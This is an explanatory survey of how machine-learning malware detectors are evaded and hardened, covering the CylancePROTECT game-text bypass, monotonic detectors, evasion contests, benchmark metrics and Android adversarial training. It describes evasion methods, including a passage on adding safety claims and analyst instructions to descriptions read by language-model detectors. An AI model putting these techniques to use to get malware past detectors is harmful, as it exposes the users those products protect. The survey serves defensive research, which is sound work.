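Catillo and colleagues complain that these competing repairs make it hard to keep experiments up to date. The repairs also make results harder to compare, because two papers may both report scores "on CICIDS2017" when one tested its detector on 1,507 flows of web password guessing and the other on 151.

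## CylancePROTECT, 2019: how text from a game made malware look safe

The errors in CICIDS2017 mainly affected research, but a fault in CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, exposed paying customers. A small Australian security company reported the fault in July 2019. The product's model treated text from a popular online game as such strong evidence of safety that it classified most known malware as harmless once the company's researchers added the text.

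Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought for $1.4 billion, promoted CylancePROTECT as an alternative to antivirus software that needs constant signature updates. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance trained its model on about a billion files and retrained it roughly every six months. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, said the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the model took precedence.

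### How the product scored a file

Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered CylancePROTECT and described its design in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019). The product examined a Windows program without running it and converted its properties into 7,000 numbers. A neural network then reduced these to a single score, from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless.

Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on the readable text in a program, such as error messages and menu labels. This text can be good evidence of what the program is for, but an attacker can add text to the file without changing what the program does, because the computer never runs the added text. Other properties, such as the number of sections in the file, are harder to change.

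A separate component could override the network's score. It compared the file with a few dozen families of known programs, and if the file was similar enough to one of them, the product accepted or blocked it. The game was on Cylance's allow-list, the group of known programs whose matches were accepted.

### Skylight's test

Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight first considered making malware resemble a program on the allow-list. They gave up on this because the comparison used thousands of features, some very hard to change. They then guessed that Cylance had retrained its main network to recognise the listed programs, and that the network might now score files as safer if they contained text from those programs. When they added text from the game to Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, its score rose from −852 to +999. The text fooled the main network, and the allow-list had only led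 them to the game.

They repeated the test on the Center for Internet Security's list of the ten leading malware programs of May 2019, and all ten passed. They also tried 384 malicious files from online collections. About 84% passed at first, and a further step raised the share to 88.54%, or 340 files. According to Vice, the average score of the 384 files on the product's scale rose from −920 before the change to +630 after it. Skylight also ran some of the modified programs on machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and no other part of the product stopped them.

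The test shows that the bypass worked on a wide range of malware, but not that this game's text worked better than other text. Skylight did not report a comparison with text from ordinary office software, for example. In September it added that many other games worked just as well, which suggests that the network favoured text typical of games, or perhaps of harmless software in general.

### The dispute and the fix

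Skylight published its findings on 18 July without warning Cylance. Ashkenazy explained in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that he and Zini did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. They called it "universal" because the same text worked on almost any malicious program, whereas attackers usually have to adapt each program separately.

BlackBerry (2019) rejected that word three days later, saying that the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. It had already corrected the scoring on its own servers and promised new software for customers' machines within days. The correction added checks for tampering during feature extraction, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

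On 1 August, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes notices about security flaws, released *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The notice gives two success rates for the bypass, about 85% from Skylight's report and 50% from Cylance's internal testing. It does not describe Cylance's test, so the reason for the gap is unclear. CERT/CC pointed out that an attacker would need little effort or skill in either case. The next day, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed users to the notice.

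CERT/CC expected the fix to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar tricks harder to find. It doubted that the fix went further, because the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to evade detection. It inferred this from successful attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, but said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would limit attackers more than in those fields. It advised customers to add other layers of detection.

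BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019) reports that the testing company SE Labs modified common malware using Skylight's technique and others, and that the updated CylancePROTECT caught every variation. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement doesn't give the number of files or a false positive rate. The next day, Skylight said that it had been unable to check the business edition, but that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance SmartAV. Both statements can be true because they concern different editions.

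### Did false alarms cause the problem?

The allow-list's existence is well established. Skylight found it in the software, and CERT/CC also referred to the product's "white-listing functionality". Cylance's reason for adding it is less certain. Skylight wrote that it could only speculate, but suggested that the main model had been making errors that Cylance needed to correct quickly. Ashkenazy was more definite in Vice, saying that Cylance had been getting false positives for games. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* qualified this explanation with "perhaps", and the analyst firm KuppingerCole with "supposedly". Permeh conceded to Vice that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of features typical of good files, but this does not confirm why Cylance added the allow-list.

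The link between the allow-list and the bias is also a guess. The success of the game's text fits Skylight's idea that Cylance had retrained the network on the listed programs, but a network trained on enough games might have learned the same bias without any list.

KuppingerCole argued that developers undo the benefits of machine learning when they use overrides to remove false positives, and that better training might have made the allow-list unnecessary. Skylight's analysis only partly supports this. Its researchers judged the override too hard to imitate but found the trained network easy to fool. If their guess about retraining is right, building the exemption into the network made it easier to exploit than keeping it as a separate list would have.

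Correcting a false alarm can make a detector easier for attackers to evade, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a detector adds up points for suspicious features and raises an alarm above 5. It gives 3 points for hidden code, 4 for reading other programs' memory, and 2 for sending out passwords. A harmless game hides its code to deter piracy and reads other programs' memory to catch cheats, so it scores 7 and causes a false alarm. Training corrects this by giving each piece of the game's text −0.5 points.

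| Program | Points for suspicious features | Pieces of game text | Score with negative weights | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 7 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Malware A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Malware A with game text | 9 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Malware B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With negative weights, the detector labels the game safe and catches both malware programs, so it would make no errors on a test set of undisguised files. But it labels malware A safe once its author adds the game's text. Cylance's network was more complicated than a sum, so its scores would not have changed in such even steps, but added text could similarly outweigh signs of harm.

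The last column shows the most direct remedy, removing the negative weights. The added text then has no effect, but the game causes a false alarm again. Raising the threshold to 8 stops the false alarm and still catches malware A, but misses malware B. Ashkenazy made a similar point about Cylance, telling Vice that it could not be simple to retrain the model without losing accuracy or raising more false alarms.

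### Detectors that added content cannot fool

A detector is monotonic if raising the value of any feature never lowers the suspicion score $s$ it assigns. In symbols, $s(x) \le s(x')$ whenever no feature in $x'$ is lower than in $x$. An attacker who can only raise feature values therefore cannot make the detector miss malware it would otherwise catch.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed this for malware more than a year before the Cylance case. Much of their work went into choosing features that attackers could easily change in only one direction. For example, a program can easily open extra files, but ransomware can't avoid opening the files it encrypts. They dropped features that were easy to change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They reversed others so that every easy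 change would raise suspicion. An attacker can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily obtain one, so they counted the absence of a signature as suspicious.

Incer and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, on files and scan results from VirusTotal. On average over five test periods, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary one caught 74.6% at 0.9%. They called the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. Part of the difference may come from the features dropped from the monotonic detector, because the ordinary one used all of them.

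In one test period, lowering the monotonic detector's false positive rate from 0.75% to 0.24% reduced its detection rate from 59% to 37%. The ordinary detector still detected 59% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.34%.

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied a similar idea to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. After each training step they set any negative weights to zero, so the network could learn signs of harm but not of safety. They then attacked the ordinary and constrained networks with full knowledge of each, adding an unused section to each of 1,000 malicious files. The attack got 95.4% of the files past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the constrained one.

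On undisguised files, the constraint lowered recall from 97.2% to 88.8% but barely changed precision, which went from 91.3% to 90.8%. At the thresholds used, its main effect was therefore more missed malware. Those thresholds would be unacceptable in a product, however. The published figures imply that about half the test files were malicious and that both versions flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones.

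### Where the guarantee fails

In theory, none of Fleshman's files should have evaded the constrained network. The 0.6% that did succeeded because MalConv pads every file to the same length. Malware in the training data tended to be smaller than harmless software and so had more padding, which the network learned to treat as slight evidence of malware. Adding a section to a file replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Later researchers found other ways to evade the constrained network by adding content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) attributes this to the layer that converts bytes into numbers, which prevents the network from being truly monotonic even with non-negative weights.

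Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) showed with Windows programs, in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, that the choice of features can cause the same problem. They point out that the guarantee holds only if the score rises with the features and nothing the attacker can do to the file lowers a feature. Features that measure proportions break the second condition, because adding one kind of byte reduces the share of every other kind. On a standard feature set that includes such proportions, a monotonic network resisted all eight of their attacks for only 71.5% of the malware tested, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

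They also chose 40 features that are hard to lower. Monotonic boosted trees using these features resisted every attack but separated malware from harmless files poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 76.2% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). Ordinary boosted trees using the same features reached 92.3% and still resisted the attacks on 99.0% of the malware. Most of the measured protection therefore came from the features. But the monotonic version has a guarantee that covers untested attacks, as long as the attacker can't lower any of the features.

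Incer and colleagues considered it infeasible for malware authors to get a trusted company's signature, but that assumption can stop being true. Microsoft has since described malware authors who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates. Incer's list of trusted signers was narrower, limited to well-known companies with a clean record in the data, but it would need regular checking.

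### What monotonic detectors cost now

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared several monotonic detectors with their ordinary versions on Android apps. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. About a tenth of the apps were malware.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotonic | Relative loss |
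|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 0.31 | 0.24 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 0.38 | 0.24 | 37% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.38 | 0.13 | 65% |
| MalSets (neural network) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 20% |

Adding content did not make any of the monotonic versions miss malware they had previously caught. The strongest attack, which used full knowledge of the model, made each ordinary detector in the table miss at least 95% of the malware it had caught. The attacks only added code from harmless apps, so the results do not cover attackers who remove or hide suspicious code.

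MalSets, Herzog's own design, keeps only the strongest signal from an app's features on each of 200 internal measures, whereas the first layer of an ordinary network adds up the contributions of all the features. It then combines the measures with non-negative weights. Extra features can raise a measure but never lower it. The monotonic version scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, most of which had no protection against added content. Its F1 is still a fifth lower than that of the unconstrained version because it can't use evidence that an app is harmless. If a malicious app differs from a harmless one only by lacking such evidence, a monotonic detector can't flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one.

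### Use in products

An organisation can avoid much of this loss by running a monotonic detector beside an ordinary one and raising an alarm if either flags the file. Incer and colleagues tested such a pair and caught 73% of malware at an FPR of about 1%, nearly as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotonic detector caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker could not disguise those files with the changes the researchers considered easy. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, so those files remained open to evasion. Each detector adds its own false alarms, so both needed stricter thresholds to keep the total FPR near 1%.

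Microsoft has used a similar arrangement, adding monotonic models to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, before Skylight's disclosure. It had three running by about the time of the Cylance case. These models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so Microsoft combines the results of both. It reported that one monotonic model was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month, and said that such models were key to preventing attacks like the game-text attack. It did not report how many harmless programs they blocked.

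## Windows malware benchmarks: catching evasive files at a fixed false positive rate

Unless claims like BlackBerry's and Microsoft's come with a false positive rate, readers can't tell whether a detector resists evasion or simply flags a great many files. Researchers can measure evasion and false positives together on public benchmarks if they use the same threshold for both. The results of a 2019 contest are hard to interpret because its detectors had such different false positive rates.

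### The 2019 evasion contest

The security company Endgame, which soon became part of Elastic, ran the contest with the testing firm MRG Effitas and with VMRay, which makes a sandbox for running suspicious programs in isolation and recording what they do. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs, along with the code and parameters of three detectors that examine files without running them. They had to alter each program so that the detectors labeled it benign, without changing how it behaved in the sandbox. They earned one point for each detector that each program evaded, for a maximum of 150.

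Two of the detectors were MalConv and its non-negative version, the neural networks from the previous section. The third applied boosted decision trees, built with a tool called LightGBM, to features such as a program's headers and the libraries it imports. All three were trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER, a public dataset of Windows files.

Endgame lowered the thresholds until every detector caught all 50 original programs. According to Elastic, the trees then had a false positive rate below 0.5%, while both neural networks flagged more than half of harmless files. Elastic acknowledged that none of the models was "production-worthy". In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) tested the detectors on a clean installation of Windows. MalConv flagged 71% of the installation's 448 programs, the non-negative version flagged 88%, and the trees flagged none.

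About 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one model, according to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. William Fleshman, lead author of the paper on non-negative networks, was the first to score 150, which meant evading all three models with all 50 programs. Another contestant did so a few hours later, and Ceschin's team also did. The low number of successful contestants is poor evidence that evasion was difficult, because the submission system rejected some valid files and accepted some invalid ones for about three weeks, and MRG Effitas doesn't report how many of the others made a serious attempt.

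A file that passes at a low threshold also passes at any higher one, so a file that succeeded in the contest would still pass if the thresholds were raised to a practical level. Evading the neural networks was remarkable because the altered malware had to look safer than most harmless files.

Failed evasion attempts are much less informative, because nobody can evade a detector that flags everything, and the non-negative network came close to doing so. An altered file might have lost most of its suspicion score and still triggered an alarm, even though it would have passed at any threshold a customer would accept. The contest couldn't rank the three models either, because a count of successful evasions would have compared trees that flagged fewer than 1 in 200 harmless files with networks that flagged more than 1 in 2.

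A complete antivirus product could still catch a winning file. MRG Effitas found that ordinary signature scanning caught most of the files contestants had disguised by appending data. Other disguises worked better, and at least one commercial learned detector missed an altered file after catching the original, much as CylancePROTECT had done a month earlier. MRG Effitas recommended combining several detection methods, but thought this would probably produce more false alarms.

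The organisers added a track for defenders' own models the following year, as CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports. The winning entry, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), combined several kinds of model with other defences and resisted various attacks.

### Why antivirus makers want so few false alarms

Suppose an antivirus product scans 100,000 harmless files on each of 10,000 machines. At an FPR of 0.01%, it would raise ten false alarms per machine, or 100,000 in total. At an FPR of 1%, which many benchmarks use, it would raise 1,000 per machine, or ten million in total.

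Many of these alarms would be about the same files. If every machine held the same files, the detector would be wrong about the same ten on every machine, and the maker could stop all 100,000 alarms by adding ten entries to an allow-list. If no two machines shared a file, the alarms would involve 100,000 different files. Real organisations fall in between, because their machines share an operating system and office software but also hold programs that few other machines have.

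Benchmarks usually remove duplicate files, so wrongly flagging a program found on one machine raises the false positive rate as much as wrongly flagging a program found on every machine. Flagging the widespread program is much worse for the detector's maker because it interrupts every user at once, although it is also easier to notice and correct.

In *Malware Bytes* (2024), Holt and Raff trace the demand for low FPRs to home users, the first customers for antivirus software. A false alarm interrupts their work, and someone has to repair the damage and add the program to an allow-list. Users stop using the product when this annoys them too much, a limit Holt and Raff call the "friction ceiling". In *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), Nguyen, Raff and colleagues write that malware detection often requires an FPR of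 0.01% or lower. Raff co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent evidence for that requirement, but the arithmetic above supports it.

Some users have different priorities. Holt and Raff give the example of forensic investigators who already believe a machine is infected and would rather examine many harmless files than miss the malicious one. Other government teams have to assess every file they receive, so they need a ranking from most to least suspicious more than a yes-or-no verdict.

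### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

Endgame released the first EMBER dataset in 2018 so that researchers could compare malware detectors on the same data. It contained features from about a million Windows files, and the detector released with it had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.99911. *EMBER2024* (2025), from CrowdStrike, which employs one of the original dataset's creators, calls that dataset too "easy" because such a high score left little room to show that a new method was better. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, found that simple baselines, including a model that uses only one feature, do well on malware benchmarks. They partly attribute this to a few dominant features that bias the results, and they analysed EMBER's features in depth.

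*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement, which has 3,238,315 files in six formats: three kinds of Windows program, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. The team collected files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. It chose 50,500 a week, half malicious and half harmless, and excluded near-duplicates within each week. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, so a detector never trains on files from the ordinary test period.

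The labels come from about 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal. Joyce and colleagues rescanned each apparently harmless file at least 30 days after it first appeared, and labelled it harmless only if no product flagged it. They labelled a file malicious if at least five products with no known business or data-sharing links to one another flagged it, and discarded files in between.

The delay gives antivirus makers time to correct early mistakes. But discarding disputed files makes the test easier than real use, as Arp and colleagues warned. Malware that every product still misses after the delay, whether by chance or by an attacker's design, is labeled harmless, which can inflate the measured FPR.

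The challenge set consists of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first but at least five flagged later. About three quarters are Windows programs. Joyce and colleagues collected them over all 64 weeks and kept them out of the ordinary training and test sets. These files evaded real products, which makes them more realistic than malware that researchers altered themselves. Some may have escaped detection because they were new rather than because anyone had disguised them, and the set excludes malware that the products never caught.

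On the ordinary test set, a LightGBM detector trained on all six formats caught 94.48% of malware at an FPR of 1%. For the challenge set, Joyce and colleagues report only areas under curves, with no detection rate at 1% or any other fixed FPR. Those areas show that the challenge files are harder to detect, but not how many the detector would miss at a given FPR.

### What the area under the curve hides

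The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.9969 on the ordinary test and 0.9542 on the challenge set. Both tests used the same 303,000 harmless files, so the difference comes entirely from the malware. The share of pairs in which the harmless file scored higher rose fifteenfold, from 0.3% to 4.6%.

The AUC also averages detection over every FPR from 0% to 100%, but an antivirus product operates at an FPR below 1%. Two hypothetical detectors show how much this average can hide about detection at low FPRs.

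| Detector | Malware scoring above all harmless files | Remaining malware | AUC | Detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1%, below all harmless files | 0.99 | 99% |
| B | 60% | 40%, above 97.5% of harmless files | 0.99 | 60% |

Detector B ranks its remaining malware near the top, so its AUC barely falls. But 2.5% of harmless files score higher than that malware, so detecting it requires an FPR of at least 2.5%.

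Joyce and colleagues consider the area under the precision-recall curve more informative for the challenge set. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and it fell from 0.9971 on the ordinary test to 0.5722 on the challenge test. Part of the fall is because malicious files made up 50% of the ordinary test but only 2% of the challenge test. At an FPR of 1%, a detector would raise 3,030 false alarms on the 303,000 harmless files, so even if it caught all 6,315 malicious files, its precision would be only 68%.

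But the base rate can't explain the whole fall. The team also tested the detector on the same harmless files mixed with 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. The base rate in this test was even lower, about 0.9%, yet the area was 0.8992. The challenge files are therefore much harder to detect than ordinary malware from new families.

Simple bounds on the two areas show only that the detection rate on the challenge set is between about 13% and about 96% at an FPR of 1%.

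Newer detectors show the same problem at lower FPRs. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, built detectors on language models that answer a fixed question with a probability instead of text. The models read a description of each program, including its imported functions, text and reconstructed code. Two of the detectors had AUCs of 0.9943 and 0.9946, but at an FPR of 0.1% the first caught 46.59% of malware and the second 59.15%.

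Slightly different scores for a few files could change the result of that comparison, because the test had 6,126 harmless files and an FPR of 0.1% allowed only six false positives. Even EMBER2024's much larger test set would allow only about 30 false positives at an FPR of 0.01%.

The results at an FPR of 0.1% are also optimistic because their thresholds come from the test data, a practice that Arp and colleagues warn against. When Basciano and colleagues set thresholds in advance for an FPR of 1%, the actual rate on new harmless files ranged from 0.95% to 1.91%, depending on the detector. The detector that caught 59.15% at an FPR of 0.1% caught 93.47% with its preset threshold, but its FPR was 1.45%. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the target FPR from the actual one, and warn that earlier evaluation methods could give misleading results.

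### Detection on files from other sources

Holt and Raff learned from a failed field trial how much the source of the training files matters. Their team had taken all its harmless files from a clean installation of Windows, so the detector learned to treat Microsoft's copyright notice as the sign of a harmless file. It did well in the laboratory, but the first outside users reported that it labelled everything as malware, and they refused to continue.

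*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in a learned filter that decides which files need a closer look in a sandbox. The filter sent on 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar toolchains, the software that developers use to turn source code into programs, but 29.9% of harmless files built with an unfamiliar one.

Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, ran cross-dataset tests on a larger scale. They trained tree-based detectors on EMBER's 2018 edition and BODMAS, a collection of Windows files from 2019 and 2020. They then tested the detectors on held-out files from the same sources and on four other collections. TRITIUM contains malware found in real use in 2022. INFERNO contains malware made with tools that security testers use to imitate attackers. SOREL-20M contains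 about 20 million files, and ERMDS contains files whose contents researchers had disguised, or obfuscated.

The best detector on the original sources was a LightGBM model. The table also shows results for a LightGBM model with ERMDS added to its training data.

| Test data | AUC, original training | Detection at 1% FPR, original | Detection at 0.1% FPR, original | Detection at 1% FPR, with ERMDS | Detection at 0.1% FPR, with ERMDS |
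|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 0.998 | 97.50% | 91.25% | 96.90% | 89.61% |
| TRITIUM | 0.998 | 96.28% | 81.10% | 95.96% | 77.54% |
| INFERNO | 0.977 | 86.47% | 81.91% | 86.18% | 45.15% |
| SOREL-20M | 0.949 | 35.46% | 14.78% | 6.04% | 0.19% |
| ERMDS | 0.550 | 9.36% | 2.97% | – | – |

On SOREL-20M, the original model had an AUC of 0.949 but missed nearly two thirds of the malware at an FPR of 1%. Another of the team's detectors had an AUC of 0.954 on the same files and caught 54.64% of the malware. That AUC is almost identical to EMBER2024's figure for its challenge set. These results don't establish the unreported detection rate for the challenge set, but they show how low detection can be when the AUC is about 0.95.

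Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in the sources, changes over time and obfuscation. Changes over time can't be the only cause, because the researchers date SOREL-20M from 2017 to 2019, which overlaps with the training data, while the detector did well on TRITIUM, whose malware is from 2022. Earlier detectors trained on SOREL-20M caught more than 90% of its malware at an FPR of 0.1%, so the dataset isn't inherently difficult. The way each organisation collected its files therefore probably matters a good deal.

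Training on obfuscated files didn't solve the problem. It slightly lowered detection on the original sources, although that test now also included ERMDS files, and it cut detection on SOREL-20M from 35% to 6%. The large drop on INFERNO at an FPR of 0.1% is less reliable because INFERNO has only 1,432 harmless files, so the threshold depends on the scores of one or two of them.

The F1 score, a common summary measure, would have hidden the original detector's failure on ERMDS. Its F1 there was 84%, although its AUC was close to chance. Those two scores are impossible together with the 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files that the paper lists, so the two counts are probably swapped. If so, a detector that flagged every file would also have an F1 of about 84%.

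### Evasion when the false positive rate is fixed

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared MalConv with boosted trees, which wasn't possible in the 2019 contest. They trained 30 detectors on the same EMBER files from 2017 or earlier and set each threshold for an FPR of 1% where the design allowed it. They measured F1 on files from the same collection and on files dated 2019 to 2022.

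The evasion test applied automatic attacks to 5,000 malicious programs. The attacks had access to a detector's scores but not its inner workings, and they replaced unimportant bytes or inserted new content, often taken from harmless programs. The robustness score averages the detection rate over different amounts of change, from a few bytes to several megabytes. A score of 1 means the detector caught every altered file.

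| Detector | F1, same period | F1, later files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDNN (neural network) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv (neural network) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv (neural network) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 (treats the file as an image) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The five detectors score within 0.02 of one another on the ordinary test but differ clearly on the evasion test. Ponte and colleagues credit the trees' success to features that experts designed using knowledge of how Windows programs work. *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware* also found that trees did better on newer files, without any attack. An existing LightGBM detector caught 87% of the malware at an FPR of 1.3%, while MalConv caught 62% at 1.5%.

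BBDNN's robustness may be partly accidental, because it reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file and content that an attack inserts after that point has no effect. An attacker who knew this could concentrate on the part it does read. For the later-files column, the thresholds stayed the same, but F1 combines missed malware with false alarms, so it doesn't show which of the two increased.

The attacks also left out packed programs, whose contents a tool has compressed or encrypted. Malware authors use packing to hide code, but makers of harmless software also use it, for reasons such as saving space. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) tested a detector that reads raw bytes and grouped the results by how random the bytes looked. The FPR was below 3.5% for files with low or moderate randomness and 14.24% for the most random group, which consisted mostly of packed or encrypted files. A single overall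 FPR would hide this difference. The detector missed only 0.08% of malware in the most random group. It had learned to treat random-looking content as suspicious, which helps it catch hidden malware but means that most of the false alarms affect people who use packed software.

Basciano and colleagues tested their language-model detectors against a newer evasion method: adding text to the descriptions of both malicious and harmless programs, such as claims that a file was safe or instructions to the analyst. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, their main detector's recall fell from 89.5% to 52%, and it flagged 9.3% of the harmless programs with the added text. A second version of the detector kept a recall of 72% but flagged 23% of those harmless programs, because it partly treated the added text as a sign of malware. The team changed only the descriptions, so the test doesn't show how well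 the same text would work inside real programs.

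## Android malware detectors: what adversarial training gains and costs

Researchers propose adversarial training more often than any other defence against evasion. The training program disguises some of the malicious examples, and the detector learns to catch them along with the rest. Unlike a monotonic detector, one trained this way can still treat some features as signs of safety, so it may lose less accuracy. However, it isn't guaranteed to catch disguises that differ from those in its training. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Android, where researchers have large collections of time-stamped apps and human-readable features.

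### From a change of features to a working app

DREBIN records an app's permissions, system calls, web addresses and components, the hardware it needs and the kinds of request it will answer. A large collection of apps yields about 1.5 million possible features, and any one app has very few of them. Like DREBIN, RAMDA describes apps in ones and zeros, but it has only 379 features and packs its information much more densely. With either, researchers measure how much a disguise changes an app by counting the features it flips.

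Pierazzi and colleagues added features to malicious apps by copying in pieces of code from harmless ones, and kept the apps working by making sure the copied code never ran. Each piece also brought unintended features, some of which made the app look more suspicious, so their program estimated a piece's total effect before using it.

Researchers attacked DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Before the apps were disguised, DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, a recall of 90%. Sec-SVM caught 4,108, or 69%, even though the researchers had chosen its settings to lose no more than 2% of the AUC. The attack then got every app past both detectors, not counting apps on which the code-copying tool crashed.

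It also depends on what counts as a working app. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier teams had mostly checked whether an altered app would install and start. Malware often works in the background, so an app can pass that check after losing its harmful function. Scano's team ran each original app and its altered version on a real phone and checked whether the altered version still called the same system functions.

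| Attack | Passed basic checks | Ran without errors | Kept its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi's, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Pierazzi's, repaired | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The original version of Pierazzi's program built only four altered apps out of 100 for DREBIN and none for Sec-SVM. Scano's team fixed two faults in it to get the results in the second row, for which the paper gives both 32 and 38 as the final count. ADE and AdvDroidZero are other published attacks. ADE could not build any apps from the team's own data, so its row covers apps that its creators had released.

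This doesn't make the detectors safe, because DroidBreaker, the team's own attack, works better. It makes small changes and discards any that would stop the app from building. With full knowledge of the detector, it evaded DREBIN by changing one feature on average and Sec-SVM by changing 6.2, compared with 20.7 and 26.6 for the repaired version of Pierazzi's attack. When DroidBreaker could only submit apps and read their scores, ten attempts were enough to disguise 96% of apps in one dataset and 85% in another, averaged over several detectors. Counting apps that stopped working as failures lowers these figures to about 88% and 78%.

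On VirusTotal, the average share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. Just signing the apps with a different certificate lowered the share to 22%, which suggests that some scanners were matching known files rather than analyzing their contents.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's weights to make its errors on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that process. With $x$ for an app's features and $\delta$ for a change to them, as before, the objective is

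$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_0\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

In the formula, $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's output moves away from the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights. $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of features that the change $\delta$ flips, and $\epsilon$ is the largest number allowed. The maximum finds the disguise within that limit that makes the detector most wrong. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over examples from the training data $D$, and the minimum finds the weights that make this average smallest. Training alternates between the two steps because each new set of weights has new weak points. A simpler method, adversarial retraining, generates disguised examples with some attack and adds them to the original training set.

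An invented example shows where the benefit and the cost come from. A linear detector raises an alarm when an app scores above 0. It gives 3 points for sending text messages and −2 points each for a maps library and a payment library. A malicious app that sends text messages scores 3. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the worst disguise adds one library, and the app scores 1 and still raises an alarm. If $\epsilon$ is 2, the disguise adds both libraries, and the score falls to −1. Adversarial training then shrinks the two negative weights, say to −1 each, so the disguised app scores 1 and raises an alarm again.

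But a harmless delivery app that sends text messages and uses both libraries has the same features. Its score also rises from −1 to 1, so it now causes a false alarm. No detector can separate the two apps using only these three features. A larger $\epsilon$ makes such collisions more likely.

Finding the worst disguise exactly would take too long, so researchers approximate it with an attack. Two common attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), change the features directly without checking whether a working app could have the resulting features. PGD tends to find disguises that the detector gets wrong with high confidence, while JSMA finds less extreme ones.

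Bostani and colleagues report that PGD and JSMA take less than a tenth of a second per example, whereas attacks that produce real apps take more than 200 seconds. The team cut the time for real apps to about one second by working out beforehand which features each code change would affect, but one pass through the training data could still take about 15 hours.

### Which detectors benefit

Earlier studies usually hardened one kind of model on one set of features. Bostani and colleagues built Rubik, a framework for varying these choices separately. They used two datasets, DREBIN20 (about 150,000 apps) and APIGraph (about 323,000). Roughly a tenth of the apps were malicious. They described the apps with RAMDA's features and with the 10,000 most distinctive DREBIN features, and trained linear models, decision trees and neural networks.

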